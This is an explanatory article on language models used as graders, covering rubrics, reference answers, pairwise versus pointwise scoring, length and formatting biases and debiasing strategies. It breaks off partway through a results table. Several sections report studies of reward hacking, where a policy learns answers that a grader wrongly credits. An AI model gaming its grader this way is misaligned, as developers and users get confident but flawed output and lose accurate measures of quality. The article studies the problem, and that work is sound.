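# Reward hacking and shortcut failures when language models grade AI outputs

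## How a language model grades another model's output

A grader, also called an LLM judge or autograder, is a language model that scores another language model's output. Developers use graders to compare models on benchmarks, sort training data, and supply the reward in reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model writes answers, receives a numerical score for each, and becomes more likely to write the kind of answer that scored higher. Graders are inexpensive to run, and on some tasks they agree with human raters about as often as human raters agree with each other. They also make systematic errors, sometimes giving a high score to a long, tidy, confident answer that contains a serious mistake. These errors distort benchmark results. They can do more damage in training, where a model can learn to write whatever the grader scores highly, whether or not it is correct, a problem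 researchers call reward hacking.

### What goes in and what comes out

Every grader receives a task, at least one answer to it, and instructions for judging. In *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, Biskupski and Kleber (2026) treat a grader as one model paired with one prompt. They tested 37 models with five prompt designs, and the best prompt depended heavily on the model. Their graders returned a verdict, such as "harmful" or "not harmful", with an explanation.

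In pointwise grading, the grader scores one answer alone. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a typical prompt, in which the grader gets the question and the response, considers helpfulness, accuracy and clarity, writes out its reasoning and ends with a whole number from 1 to 10. In pairwise grading, the grader gets two responses to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie. The written criteria are called the rubric, which can be as short as three words, as in the prompt above, or as detailed as a dozen checks written for a single question.

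Some graders also get a reference answer known to be correct, so they only have to compare the response with it rather than know the answer themselves. Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, gave graders trivia questions with short reference answers and allowed them to output only one word, "correct" or "incorrect". Many of the graders sometimes went wrong even on a response that matched the reference word for word, which ought to be easy to grade.

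With a detailed rubric, the grader can decide each criterion separately, yes or no, and a few lines of code turn the decisions into a score. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, compute it as a weighted share:

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $c_j$ is 1 if the grader finds criterion $j$ satisfied and 0 otherwise, and $w_j$ is its weight. The weights are 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones and 0.3 for optional ones. An answer that meets one essential and one optional criterion but misses an important one scores 1.3 out of 2.0, or 0.65.

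### Measuring, filtering, rewarding

The most visible use of model grading is measurement. For *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) collected the AI Overviews that Google showed above its search results for about 3,500 health questions in September 2026. The questions came from HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark in which physicians wrote separate criteria for each question. An answer might earn 7 points for stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections, or lose 8 for advising a patient to double a dose of warfarin after missing one. There were 41,180 criteria to check, and the team's own coders had no clinical training, so the team used GPT-4.1 as the grader. The overviews earned 38.2% of the available points.

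That percentage is only as accurate as GPT-4.1's decisions. Agnoli and colleagues compared GPT-4.1 with physicians on 3,000 examples that physicians had already graded, and it agreed with the physicians slightly more closely than they agreed with each other. However, this test repeated HealthBench's own validation, and no physician graded Google's overviews.

Developers also use graders to clean data. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) lists labelling, filtering noisy inputs and verifying annotations among the tasks developers give them. An error here lasts longer than one on a benchmark because a bad example that the grader accepts stays in the training set, and the next model learns from it.

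Graders can also supply the reward during training. Gunjal and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, by having it write 16 answers to each prompt. GPT-4o-mini scored all 16, and the training algorithm then made the better-scoring answers more likely. The model being trained is called the policy. When the grader used a rubric written for each prompt, the policy scored up to 31% better on HealthBench, in relative terms, than when the grader gave only a score from 1 to 10. GPT-4o-mini also graded HealthBench, though with the physicians' criteria, so some of the gain could reflect that grader's preferences. The gain was 7% on a multiple-choice science test, where scores don't depend on a grader's preferences. The two tests also cover different subjects, so the difference in gains doesn't establish that the grader's preferences raised the HealthBench result. It is still a reason to want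 a held-out check, which is a measure of quality that isn't available to the policy or the training grader.

Much of the appeal of grading with a language model is its low price. *Autorubric* (2026) reports grading costs of about $12 for a run of 50 training steps. With 32 prompts per step and 8 answers per prompt, the model grades roughly 12,800 answers, at about a tenth of a cent each.

### From word overlap to MT-Bench

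Older automatic measures count the words an output shares with a reference text. BLEU compares short word sequences, and ROUGE measures overlap in a similar way. Both suit tasks where good answers use similar wording. In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Recipe Generation*, Vij, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out that these measures suit recipes poorly, because a good recipe can share very little wording with the reference. Their three larger models all scored 0.00 or 0.01 on the version of BLEU that counts four-word matches, both before and after fine-tuning, which is too narrow a range to rank them. Vij and colleagues attribute the low scores to the metric, but several of their sample outputs run on into long lists of unrelated ingredients, which suggests that poor output also explains some of the scores.

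Word matching still works where the right answer is a short string. Thakur and colleagues found that checking whether responses to trivia questions contained the reference answer ranked nine models almost exactly as a human did, and about as well as GPT-4 Turbo did. A dinner recipe or a piece of medical advice has no such string to match. Human raters can judge those, but they are slow, and the cost rises with every new model.

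Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, made the case for using a language model in place of human raters. Six models answered the 80 questions in MT-Bench, which each have a follow-up and range from writing and role-play to maths and coding. Fifty-eight human raters, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on which of two answers was better, and GPT-4 judged the same pairs. With ties left out, GPT-4 agreed with a human on 85% of votes, and two humans agreed with each other on 81%, where guessing would give 50%. With ties counted, the figures drop to 66% and 63%, against 33% for guessing. Agreement was higher when the two models differed more in quality, rising from about 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for very unequal ones.

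The same paper found that GPT-4 sometimes changed its choice when the two answers swapped places. All three graders tested could favour padded answers, though GPT-4 rarely did. Its mistakes in maths are more worrying where correctness matters. In a small test of ten maths questions, with the answers shown in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials, including on a problem it could solve when asked separately. When GPT-4 first solved each question itself and was then given its solution as a reference, it failed in 3 of 20 trials.

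The 85% figure measures only how often the verdicts of GPT-4, a 2023 model, matched graduate students' preferences between chatbot answers. Zheng and colleagues did not train a model against those verdicts, and good agreement on answers that were not optimized for the judge does not establish how a model will behave once the verdicts are its reward.

### Shortcuts and reward hacking

A shortcut is a feature of an answer that a grader rewards instead of the quality that usually comes with it. The standard example is length. Thorough answers tend to be longer, so a grader that relies on length will often be right, but it will misjudge answers that are long and bad. Gunjal and colleagues list length and formatting quirks among the features that models trained on human preferences tend to rely on.

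Reward hacking happens in the policy. The grader's score is a proxy for true quality, which the developer cannot measure directly. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse et al. (2022) gave what they describe as the first formal definition of reward hacking, in which optimising an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance on the true reward. They call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward, and they show that this is a very strong condition. If the policy may be any mixture of behaviours, only trivial rewards satisfy it, such as one that gives everything the same value. Every useful grader is therefore hackable by that standard, so the standard is of little help in choosing one.

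Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, offer a definition with more grip. They start from a base policy, which for a language model is the model before this round of training. A reward counts as a proxy only if it correlates with true quality on the base policy's behaviour:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\left[\frac{\tilde R-\tilde\mu}{\tilde\sigma}\cdot\frac{R-\mu}{\sigma}\right]=r>0$$

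In this formula, $\tilde R$ is the proxy, $R$ is the true reward, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are their means and standard deviations under the base policy. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was under the base policy. In a traffic simulator, for example, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes because the two go together among ordinary human drivers, but a policy that optimises speed can break this correlation and make commutes longer. Many authors use the term more loosely, for any rise in measured reward without better performance on the intended task. This looser sense is more practical for someone monitoring a training run.

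Laidlaw and colleagues' definition helps distinguish two failures that people often confuse. First, a grader can err on ordinary answers, which a developer can measure before training begins. Second, a policy can learn to produce answers that the grader misgrades, and this can get steadily worse even if the grader doesn't change.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used a panel of three stronger models to check GPT-4o-mini's grading decisions. On answers from a policy they had not yet trained, GPT-4o-mini credited a criterion that most of the panel rejected in 10.3% of all decisions on medical prompts and 19.8% on science prompts. They then trained the policy with GPT-4o-mini as its grader. Every 25 steps, they measured the share of newly credited criteria that all three panel models rejected. This share rose from 39% to 65%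 in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science.

The 10.3% is not directly comparable with the later figures, including the 65%, because it covers every decision and goes by the panel's majority, while the later figures cover only new credits and require a unanimous panel. The evidence of learning is the rise within the later figures. With a stronger grader, GPT-OSS-120B, the share of bad new credits stayed between 15% and 28% across the two subjects and showed no upward trend.

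The definitions lead to different conclusions about the same runs. On HealthBench, the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini improved until step 200 but had lost a quarter of that improvement by step 450. It was still better than the untrained model, so on this measure it did not meet Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of reward hacking. Mahmoud and colleagues still call it reward hacking because the grader's score kept rising while the quality fell.

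### A noodle dish with three planted flaws

In an invented example of the task a grader faces, a user asks a model for chicken noodles in a peanut-style sauce, without peanuts. The model replaces the peanut butter with sunflower seed butter, one of the substitutes that Vij and colleagues list, and writes a recipe with a full ingredient list and clear numbered steps. The recipe has three flaws, added deliberately for this example. It calls for two tablespoons of salt instead of two teaspoons, roughly three times the right amount. Its instructions have the cook take the chicken off the heat at 55 °C, when the meat is still underdone. The last step adds a spoonful of peanut butter, which isn't in the ingredient list.

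Vij and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B to score recipes from 1 to 5 on six criteria. The table lists those criteria beside what a careful cook would mark down in this recipe, which no real grader has scored.

| Criterion | What it covers | What a careful cook would mark down |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Whether the instructions are easy to understand | Nothing; the steps read well |
| Completeness | Whether the necessary steps are there | Nothing; no step is missing |
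| Consistency | Logical flow and coherence | A step uses an ingredient that the list replaced |
| Practicality | Whether a cook can carry it out | Arguably the salt and the chicken, since the result is not fit to eat |
| Relevance | Fit with the aim of the recipe | The user asked for a dish without peanuts |
| Allergen safety | Whether the recipe replaces the allergen correctly | The peanut butter is back: lowest mark |

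No criterion in this rubric properly covers the salt or the chicken. The recipe is feasible to follow, so a grader that gives it full marks for practicality may be applying the criterion as written, and a stronger model would not necessarily do better. The peanut butter does fall under a criterion, but an average can hide the low score. Five marks of 5 and one of 1 average 4.3, even though a cook with an allergic guest would reject the recipe regardless of its other marks.

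Flaws like these occur without anyone planting them. Vij and colleagues print a model's waffle recipe that suggests greasing the baking sheets with butter, even though the instructions were to avoid milk. The recipe also describes 400 °F as "around room temperature". The six criteria are ordinary and have no special authority. Vij and colleagues don't report comparing the grader's scores with a human cook's, and they describe the method as quite stochastic.

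The recipe example also shows how the errors caused by a grader's weak spot can stay rare or become common. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the grader favors recipes that state an exact cooking temperature, and passes nine in ten of those that state a wrong one. If an untrained model gives a wrong temperature in 2 recipes out of 100, fewer than 2 bad recipes per 100 get past the grader, and a developer who checks a sample may never see one. Training against this grader rewards the model for putting a temperature in every recipe, whether or not it knows the right one. If 30 in 100 are now wrong, 27 get through, even though the grader's error rate hasn't changed. Exposure is how often the model produces a pattern multiplied by how often the grader wrongly accepts it. The salt error may never spread this way, because if recipes with tablespoons and teaspoons score the same, training doesn't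 favor either.

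## Choosing what the grader sees and how it scores

Anyone building the recipe grader has to decide whether to show it one recipe or two, whether to ask for one score or several, and whether to supply a correct answer for comparison. They also have to choose which model does the grading and whether the explanation comes before or after the verdict. Each choice makes some errors easier to catch and others harder.

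### One answer or two

Comparing two answers (pairwise grading) is easier than scoring one on its own (pointwise grading). A grader can struggle to decide whether a recipe deserves a 6 or a 7 and still easily see that it is better than another. But the verdict is only relative, so if both recipes undercook the chicken, one can still win, and the result doesn't show that neither is safe to serve. The order of the two answers can also affect the verdict.

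Pairwise verdicts are also easier to sway with irrelevant features. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) tested the effect of distractor features, which are traits that graders favour even though they don't make an answer better. These flipped about 35% of pairwise preferences but only 9% of absolute scores. One likely reason is that a small irrelevant advantage can decide between two close answers but may not be enough to move a score from 6 to 7.

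A different weakness of pointwise scores is that they depend on the scale. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten current reasoning models (models that work through a problem before answering) rate the sentiment and toxicity of about 500 sentences each. They used four scales, converted every score to a range of 1 to 7, and compared the results with average human ratings. The typical error per sentence was 0.44 points on the finer scales, 0–1 and 0–100, and 0.55 on the coarser ones. On a scale from −3 to 3, the graders rated toxicity 0.31 points too high on average, probably because zero reads as "neutral" and not as the middle of the range. These errors are small but could mislead a team that compares its average score with that of another team using a different scale.

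### One score or several

The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes a shift from overall scores towards itemised rubrics. *Prosa* (2026), a benchmark of Brazilian Portuguese chats, gives the usual reasons for this shift. An overall score requires the grader to weigh many qualities at once, which takes a strong model, and the final number doesn't show how it weighed them. A list of yes-or-no verdicts shows which criteria the output failed. Separate verdicts may also reduce the halo effect, in which a rater who likes one feature of a piece of work rates the others higher too. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, cite this effect as a reason to send each criterion to the grader in a separate request.

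Graders can agree well with human judgement when the criteria are concrete. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a fairly small grader, GPT-OSS-20B, agreed with human annotations on 89.3% of 664 yes-or-no items. Agreement is lower on vaguer criteria. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), graders agreed with experts 78–84% of the time on whether an answer addressed the requirements, but only 50–66% on whether its execution was clear.

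It would be easy to conclude that more splitting always gives better grades. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, tested this at RAND, a nonprofit research organisation. They compared five ways of building a grader:

- **Single rubric:** one prompt contains the task, the scale and a description of each score, and the grader returns one number.
- **Metaprompting:** a model first rewrites the rubric in more detail.
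- **List of items:** the grader checks each item that a good answer should contain in a separate request, and code adds up the results.
- **Criteria decomposition:** another model breaks the rubric into weighted criteria and subcriteria.
- **Prompt optimisation:** a program called DSPy repeatedly revises the prompt to reduce its error on synthetic examples.

Five general-purpose models applied these methods to four benchmarks that human experts had already graded. Dev and colleagues measured the average distance between the grader's score and the experts' score as a share of the scale (normalised mean absolute error). The single rubric did best overall, cutting the error by 9 percentage points on one benchmark and by 21 to 25 points on another.

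Those reductions are relative to two weak baseline graders, GPT-4.1 nano and Prometheus 1, an older model fine-tuned for grading, so they don't measure the gain from leaving a rubric whole. Comparing a single rubric with a split one on the same model is more useful for that. The table gives the errors for the strongest model overall and for one of the smaller ones, with the single rubric first and the split one second.

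| Benchmark | What the experts graded | How the grader split the task | GPT-4.1: single / split | Claude 3.5 Haiku: single / split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PERSUADE | School essays | Criteria decomposition | 0.134 / 0.136 | 0.136 / 0.180 |
| HarmBench | Responses to harmful requests | Criteria decomposition | 0.098 / 0.235 | 0.133 / 0.387 |
| BioTAQ | Long biology answers | List of items | 0.120 / 0.144 | 0.263 / 0.155 |
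| TwistDNA | Logs of AI agents ordering DNA | List of items | 0.038 / 0.086 | 0.060 / 0.081 |

Splitting never helped GPT-4.1, though the difference on essays was negligible. It helped Haiku on BioTAQ, where each question has its own list of up to 22 items, and helped two other small models there by less. The samples are small and the error ranges overlap, but the pattern fits Dev and colleagues' explanation that small models struggle with many criteria in one prompt.

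Splitting one judgement into several can hurt because any of them can be wrong, and so can the rule for combining them. HarmBench mostly tests whether a response carries out a harmful request, and nine weighted subcriteria may give partial credit to a response that experts would call a refusal. Dev and colleagues also tuned the weights on synthetic answers and suspect that the result fitted those answers too closely. Their findings are therefore stronger evidence against automatic decomposition than against expert-written checklists. The study didn't test reasoning models.

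A grader's ability to spot incomplete answers also depends on whether it splits up the candidate answer or the reference answer. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (Zhang, 2026) gave graders a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and asked whether the reference supported the candidate fully, partly or not at all. In one dataset, half the candidates contained only half of the reference's answers. GPT-4.1 recognised 16% of these incomplete answers when it broke the candidate into claims and checked each one, because nothing in them was false. It recognised 87% when it broke up the reference and looked for each part in the candidate. A single judgement with a rubric that mentioned completeness caught a little under half.

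Zhang built those labels mechanically, counting any omission as a fault. On 60 answers that Zhang labelled by hand to a looser standard, checking the candidate's claims did slightly better than the single judgement. A builder should split the answer into claims to catch false statements, or split the list of required content to catch omissions.

A grader can read the whole rubric and return a separate verdict on each criterion in one reply. Rao and Callison-Burch ran three LLM graders on seven benchmarks, both this way and with one request per criterion. Their main conclusions, about how LLM graders compare with cheaper classifiers, held in both setups.

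### With or without a reference answer

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) examined what happens when a grader can't answer the question itself. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with worked answers, and the team added 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six models answered all 200 questions. Three annotators marked each of the 1,200 responses as correct or incorrect, and the team dropped the 14% that received no clear verdict.

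Five of the six models also served as graders, so the team knew which questions each grader had answered correctly. The team tested each grader with no reference, with its own answer as the reference, and with a human-written reference. The table shows how well the graders agreed with the human verdicts when they picked the correct response from a pair, measured by Cohen's kappa. Kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance, so 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement.

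| Grader | Could it answer the question? | No reference | Own answer | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | No | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Yes | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | No | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |

A human reference helped everywhere, but most on questions the grader had got wrong. When each model graded responses to questions it couldn't answer itself, the small Qwen model with a reference did better than GPT-4o without one. The pattern was similar when graders marked one response at a time. A human reference raised GPT-4o's kappa from 0.16 to 0.81 on questions it had got wrong.

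Using the grader's own answer as a reference helped on questions the grader could solve, as Zheng and colleagues had found with GPT-4 and maths. On questions it couldn't solve, the reference was wrong. Krumdick and colleagues also tested references that people had deliberately edited to be wrong. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, the average kappa across the five graders fell from 0.46 with no reference to 0.21 with these wrong ones.

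A human doesn't necessarily have to write the reference. Using GPT-4o's answers as references, after humans had verified them, gave a kappa of 0.61, compared with 0.69 for human-written references on the same questions. The verification matters, though, because Krumdick and colleagues found wrong answers or invalid reasoning in 15 of the GPT-4 references supplied with the 40 MT-Bench questions.

The graders in this study are old, and newer models can answer more of these questions, but the same problem can still arise wherever the questions are hard for the grader. Current models grade well even on difficult material when they are given verified answers. Vaugrante and Hagendorff had their ten graders judge answers to 600 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard benchmark, with the correct answers provided, and the graders were right 96.5% of the time on average. That figure is probably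 too high, because on 553 of the questions the researchers treated the graders' own near-unanimous verdict as correct.

Reference answers suit questions with one right answer. For a request that many answers could satisfy, such as a request for a noodle recipe, a grader that compares responses with a single reference may mark down a good one for being different.

### Verdict first or reasoning first

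If the grader writes its verdict first, the explanation that follows can't change it. Asking older models for the analysis first clearly improved their agreement with human scores. In *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (NLG is natural language generation), Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 score news summaries. The correlation with human scores was 0.40 when the model gave only a score, 0.45 when it explained the score afterwards, and 0.52 when it analysed the summary first.

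Later studies find smaller gains from reasoning. Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, report that step-by-step reasoning adds very little once the criteria are clear. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's test with supplied answers, lowering the models' reasoning effort from medium to low didn't affect accuracy. That task required little more than a comparison, so the result is weak evidence about a grader that has to find an error itself.

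Asking a grader to write out its reasoning gives developers something to inspect, but it requires generating more text and can lead the grader to a wrong verdict. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) tested five recent models on medical conversations from HealthBench. The models agreed less well with physicians when they used the benchmark's official prompt, which asks for an explanation before the verdict, than when they used a plain prompt containing the original rubric. The two prompts also differ in other ways, so the explanation may not be the cause. None of these tests show how reliable a reasoning grader is when its scores are used as a training reward.

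### A general model or a fine-tuned grader

A developer can also fine-tune a model specifically for grading. Such a model can be small and cheap, and if the developer holds the weights, no supplier can change it midway through a project. But it may keep the limits of the model it started from. In Dev and colleagues' comparison, Prometheus 2, with 7 billion parameters, had an error of 0.286 on school essays, while every general-purpose model with the same rubric had an error below 0.14. Dev and colleagues attribute this mainly to the older, weaker models that the Prometheus family is built on.

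Perplexity's Decider, a newer fine-tuned grader, does much better. It is based on Qwen3.8-27B and returns a probability for each permitted answer without writing an explanation. Rao and Callison-Burch compared its accuracy with that of LLM graders that took one criterion at a time. In 27 comparisons, the Decider was significantly better in 8 and significantly worse in 5. The LLM graders cost at least 18 times as much. However, when the Decider was confidently wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 86.5% of the time, so using them to check the Decider would catch few of those errors.

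The choice between general models also matters. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that the model influenced the results more than the prompt or the scale did, and that no model was consistently the best.

### How much the wording of the rubric changes

Writing longer instructions for a grader that misses something may not help much. *Evaluating the Evaluator* (Murugadoss, Poelitz et al., 2025) tested prompts with different levels of detail on eight datasets with human scores. One prompt asked only for a quality score, another also named a criterion, such as "logicality", and another also defined the criterion and described every score from 1 to 5. GPT-4 Turbo's correlation with human scores rose from 0.414 to 0.468 when the prompt named the criterion, but only to 0.469 with the full rubric.

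Despite the average result, full rubrics helped two of the smaller models. They also helped with unusual criteria for stories and with step-by-step reasoning problems. In *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026), detailed guidelines improved agreement on a single overall score, but short keywords usually worked better for separate traits.

A more detailed prompt can also change the kind of error a grader makes. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's accuracy test, longer prompts barely changed how often the graders were right, but they cut leniency, the share of a grader's errors that are wrong passes, by 28.9 percentage points. Leniency is not the same as the false acceptance rate. Because a policy can exploit wrong passes during training, this shift could be useful in a training reward even if accuracy doesn't improve.

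Early LLM graders mixed up the criteria they were asked to score. Hu and colleagues made 18 kinds of targeted change to good texts, each meant to damage one quality and leave unrelated ones alone. Spelling mistakes lowered GPT-3.5's grammar score by 3.65 points, but inserting a fact that contradicted the source also lowered it by 2.78 points, although the sentences were still grammatical. Shuffling the sentences, which should hurt coherence, lowered the coherence score by only 0.15. GPT-4 was better at lowering the right scores but worse at leaving the others alone. Longer definitions barely helped, and explicit instructions to consider only the stated criterion brought slight, unstable improvements. The results show that a grader's scores on separate criteria can be far from independent. They date from 2024 and come from models that are now obsolete, so they don't show how often current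 graders make the same mistake.

Clearer wording can also make graders agree with each other without making them more accurate. Han and Kim had one of their five graders, Claude Opus 5.5, rewrite the parts of a rubric on which the five disagreed most. On news summaries, this raised agreement between graders by 0.069 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but agreement with human experts didn't detectably change. On two other datasets, neither kind of agreement clearly improved.

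A grader can also fail while following the rubric exactly. Suppose a rubric for the noodle dish checks only that the reply contains no peanuts and no unsafe steps. A reply about the history of peanut sauce that contains no recipe would pass, even though the rubric is meant to reward a usable recipe. This makes the measured failure rate too low, because the grader passes bad answers that the rubric's author didn't anticipate.

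A literal reading can also be too strict. The graders in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* were harsher than experts on individual rubric items, probably because they treated partly met criteria differently. A grader allowed to follow the spirit of the rubric may fail answers for reasons that appear nowhere in it. But this freedom can also help. Krumdick and colleagues saw cases where a grader identified its reference answer as wrong and correctly passed a response that contradicted it. The prompt should specify which behaviour the developer wants, such as whether an answer can fail for a serious fault that no criterion mentions.

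### The noodle recipe, graded twice

The noodle recipe's planted flaws are too much salt, underdone chicken, and peanut butter in the last step. The scores below are invented.

For an overall score, the developer asks the grader to rate how well the recipe meets the request, from 1 to 10. The prompt doesn't exclude any of the flaws, so a capable grader could catch all three. But if it returns a 7, for example, the developer can't tell whether it caught the salt and missed the peanut butter, or missed all three flaws and took off marks for a dull sauce.

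For an itemised score, the grader answers five yes-or-no questions. The table shows the correct answers.

| Check | Correct answer | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Does every step use only listed ingredients? | No | The peanut butter |
| Is the ingredient list free of peanuts? | Yes | Nothing, because the peanut butter appears only in a step |
| Does the chicken reach a safe temperature? | No | The underdone chicken |
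| Does every listed ingredient have a quantity? | Yes | Nothing, because the salt has a quantity, just the wrong one |
| Are the steps in a workable order? | Yes | Nothing |

The recipe passes three checks out of five, and the developer can see which two failed. The second check can be met in letter but not in spirit, and asking whether the finished dish is free of peanuts would fix it. The salt is harder to deal with because nobody thought to ask whether the quantities were sensible. If the salt were the only flaw, the recipe would score five out of five, even from a grader that answered every question correctly.

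A check for salt would catch the fault in this recipe, but not too much chilli in the next. A broader question, such as whether the dish would be safe and pleasant to eat, covers both, but like the overall score, it relies on the grader to notice the fault. The broader question can be used alongside the specific checks, with the peanut check as a veto so that good marks elsewhere can't outweigh a failure. A reference recipe with two teaspoons of salt could also expose the error without anyone listing it, but it might lead the grader to mark down a good recipe for using lime juice instead of vinegar.

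## Why graders reward length, formatting and familiar style

Two answers with the same content can get different scores because one is longer, better formatted or closer to the grader's own style. This is called surface bias. Developers measure it by changing one of these features while keeping the content the same, then comparing the grader's scores for the two versions.

### Changing one feature at a time

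Suppose the developer of the recipe grader collects 100 recipes in plain paragraphs, including the noodle dish, and makes three altered copies of each. One copy gets headings, another gets bold type, and the third opens with a confident line such as "This foolproof recipe gives perfect noodles every time". Every copy of the noodle recipe keeps the excess salt, the underdone chicken and the peanut butter, so a careful cook would reject them all.

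A pointwise grader scores each version separately, and the developer reports the average change in score. A pairwise grader sees the plain and altered versions together, in both orders, and the developer computes:

$$b = P(\text{altered version wins}) - P(\text{plain version wins})$$

The score runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no preference. Soumik (2026) uses it in *Judging the Judges: A Systematic Evaluation of Bias Mitigation Strategies*, which is a different study from the paper by Thakur and colleagues with the same main title. The numbers in this table are invented.

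| Change to the recipe | Altered version wins | Plain version wins | Ties | Bias score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headings | 62 | 18 | 20 | +0.44 |
| Bold type | 35 | 25 | 40 | +0.10 |
| Confident opening | 48 | 28 | 24 | +0.20 |

If the developer had made all three changes at once, a high score wouldn't have shown that headings were the main problem. The confident opening is a less clean test than the other two because it calls the recipe "foolproof", and a strict grader could reasonably mark that claim down as false. Grading some recipes twice without changing them shows how much the verdicts vary by chance.

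A feature can have a high bias score even if it only slightly influences the grader. A grader that always chose the version with headings when two recipes were otherwise identical would score +1, even if any real difference in the cooking would override that preference. To measure how strongly the grader favors headings, the developer can improve the plain recipe step by step until the grader chooses it.

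### Position

Between April and June 2025, Soumik tested five graders on pairwise comparisons: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. Newer models have since replaced most of these. To measure position bias, Soumik put the same response in both slots, so the right verdict was a tie. No grader scored above 0.04 in either direction, a net difference of two verdicts on 50 pairs. Zheng and colleagues had found a clearer effect in 2023, and Soumik suggests that better training since then explains the change.

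But identical answers are an easy case. Soumik also ran the graders on 400 pairs of real answers from MT-Bench in both orders, counting conflicting verdicts as ties. The share of ties rose from 3% to 14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4% to 21% for GPT-4o. Order therefore affected many individual verdicts, even though the average preference for either slot was close to zero. Checking only the average would miss this, because shifts towards the first answer can cancel out shifts towards the second.

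### Length

To test the effect of length, Soumik paired short answers (64 words on average) with expanded versions (178 words) that added elaboration but no new facts. Another 25 pairs compared a complete answer with a copy cut to about 40% of its length, so that the longer answer really was better. The table gives the results and the formatting scores.

| Grader | Preference for longer answers | Preference for formatted answers | Chose the complete answer over the cut one |
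|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 | 88% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 | 100% |

Three graders preferred padded answers, GPT-4o was close to neutral, and Claude leaned towards the shorter ones. Claude's score comes from a net difference of six pairs out of 50, so it could be chance. But the graders differ enough that a correction designed for one could make another worse. For example, subtracting points for length would help with Gemini 2.5 Pro but could make Claude penalise thorough answers.

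In the last column, the complete answer was also the longer one, and all five graders usually recognised it, so a developer can't simply tell a grader to prefer short answers. A good grader should reward length when it comes with content and ignore it otherwise. A test therefore needs some pairs where the longer answer adds content and some where it doesn't.

Soumik's paper also shows how easily this measurement can go wrong. In 16 of the 50 pairs, the "expanded" answer was shorter than the original, so counting verdicts by slot mixed up long and short answers. The paper's list of main claims still includes a preference for concise answers in all five graders, but the corrected figures, which are based on actual length, contradict that claim.

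### Formatting

Soumik tested formatting by comparing plain prose with the same content in markdown, a notation for headings, lists and bold type. Graders saw each pair in both orders. Formatting had a larger effect than length on every grader except Llama. It also had a much larger effect than position on every grader except GPT-4o, whose score was only +0.10.

The effect also depended on the subject. Claude chose markdown every time on maths and factual questions but had no overall preference on creative writing. Although GPT-4o's average was low, it preferred markdown on factual questions (+0.40) and plain prose on creative writing (−0.45). On instruction-following questions, which are probably the closest to recipes, all five graders preferred markdown, with scores from +0.35 to +0.80. Each subject had only ten questions, so the exact figures are uncertain.

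Some of this preference may be reasonable. A cook at the stove can find the next step faster in a numbered list than in a paragraph, so a grader that rewards the list is rewarding something useful. Soumik tested this by asking two people to choose between the versions in 30 pairs. They chose markdown 57% of the time, while four of the five graders chose it 73% to 97% of the time. Soumik concludes that the graders' preference reflects bias rather than a real advantage in readability. The comparison supports that conclusion, but one of the two people was Soumik, and they agreed on only 53% of the pairs.

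Formatting is easy to add, so a policy trained against a grader that rewards formatting can learn to use it whether or not it helps the reader.

### What the debiasing strategies changed

Soumik compared nine strategies, one of which was a plain prompt that served as the baseline. The others were:

- running each comparison in both orders
- taking a majority vote of three runs of the same model
- combining graders from different model families
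- scoring five criteria before the verdict
- reasoning step by step before the verdict
- supplying a reference answer
- two combinations of these methods

The cheaper combination put the criteria and the reasoning in one prompt and ran it in both orders.

The main analysis covered four of these strategies on five graders, which makes 20 comparisons with the baseline. With that many, one is likely to look significant by chance, so Soumik applied the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which demands stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows. Three gains in agreement with human verdicts on MT-Bench survived it:

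| Grader | Strategy | Baseline agreement | Agreement with the strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Cheaper combination | 58.0% | 69.5% |
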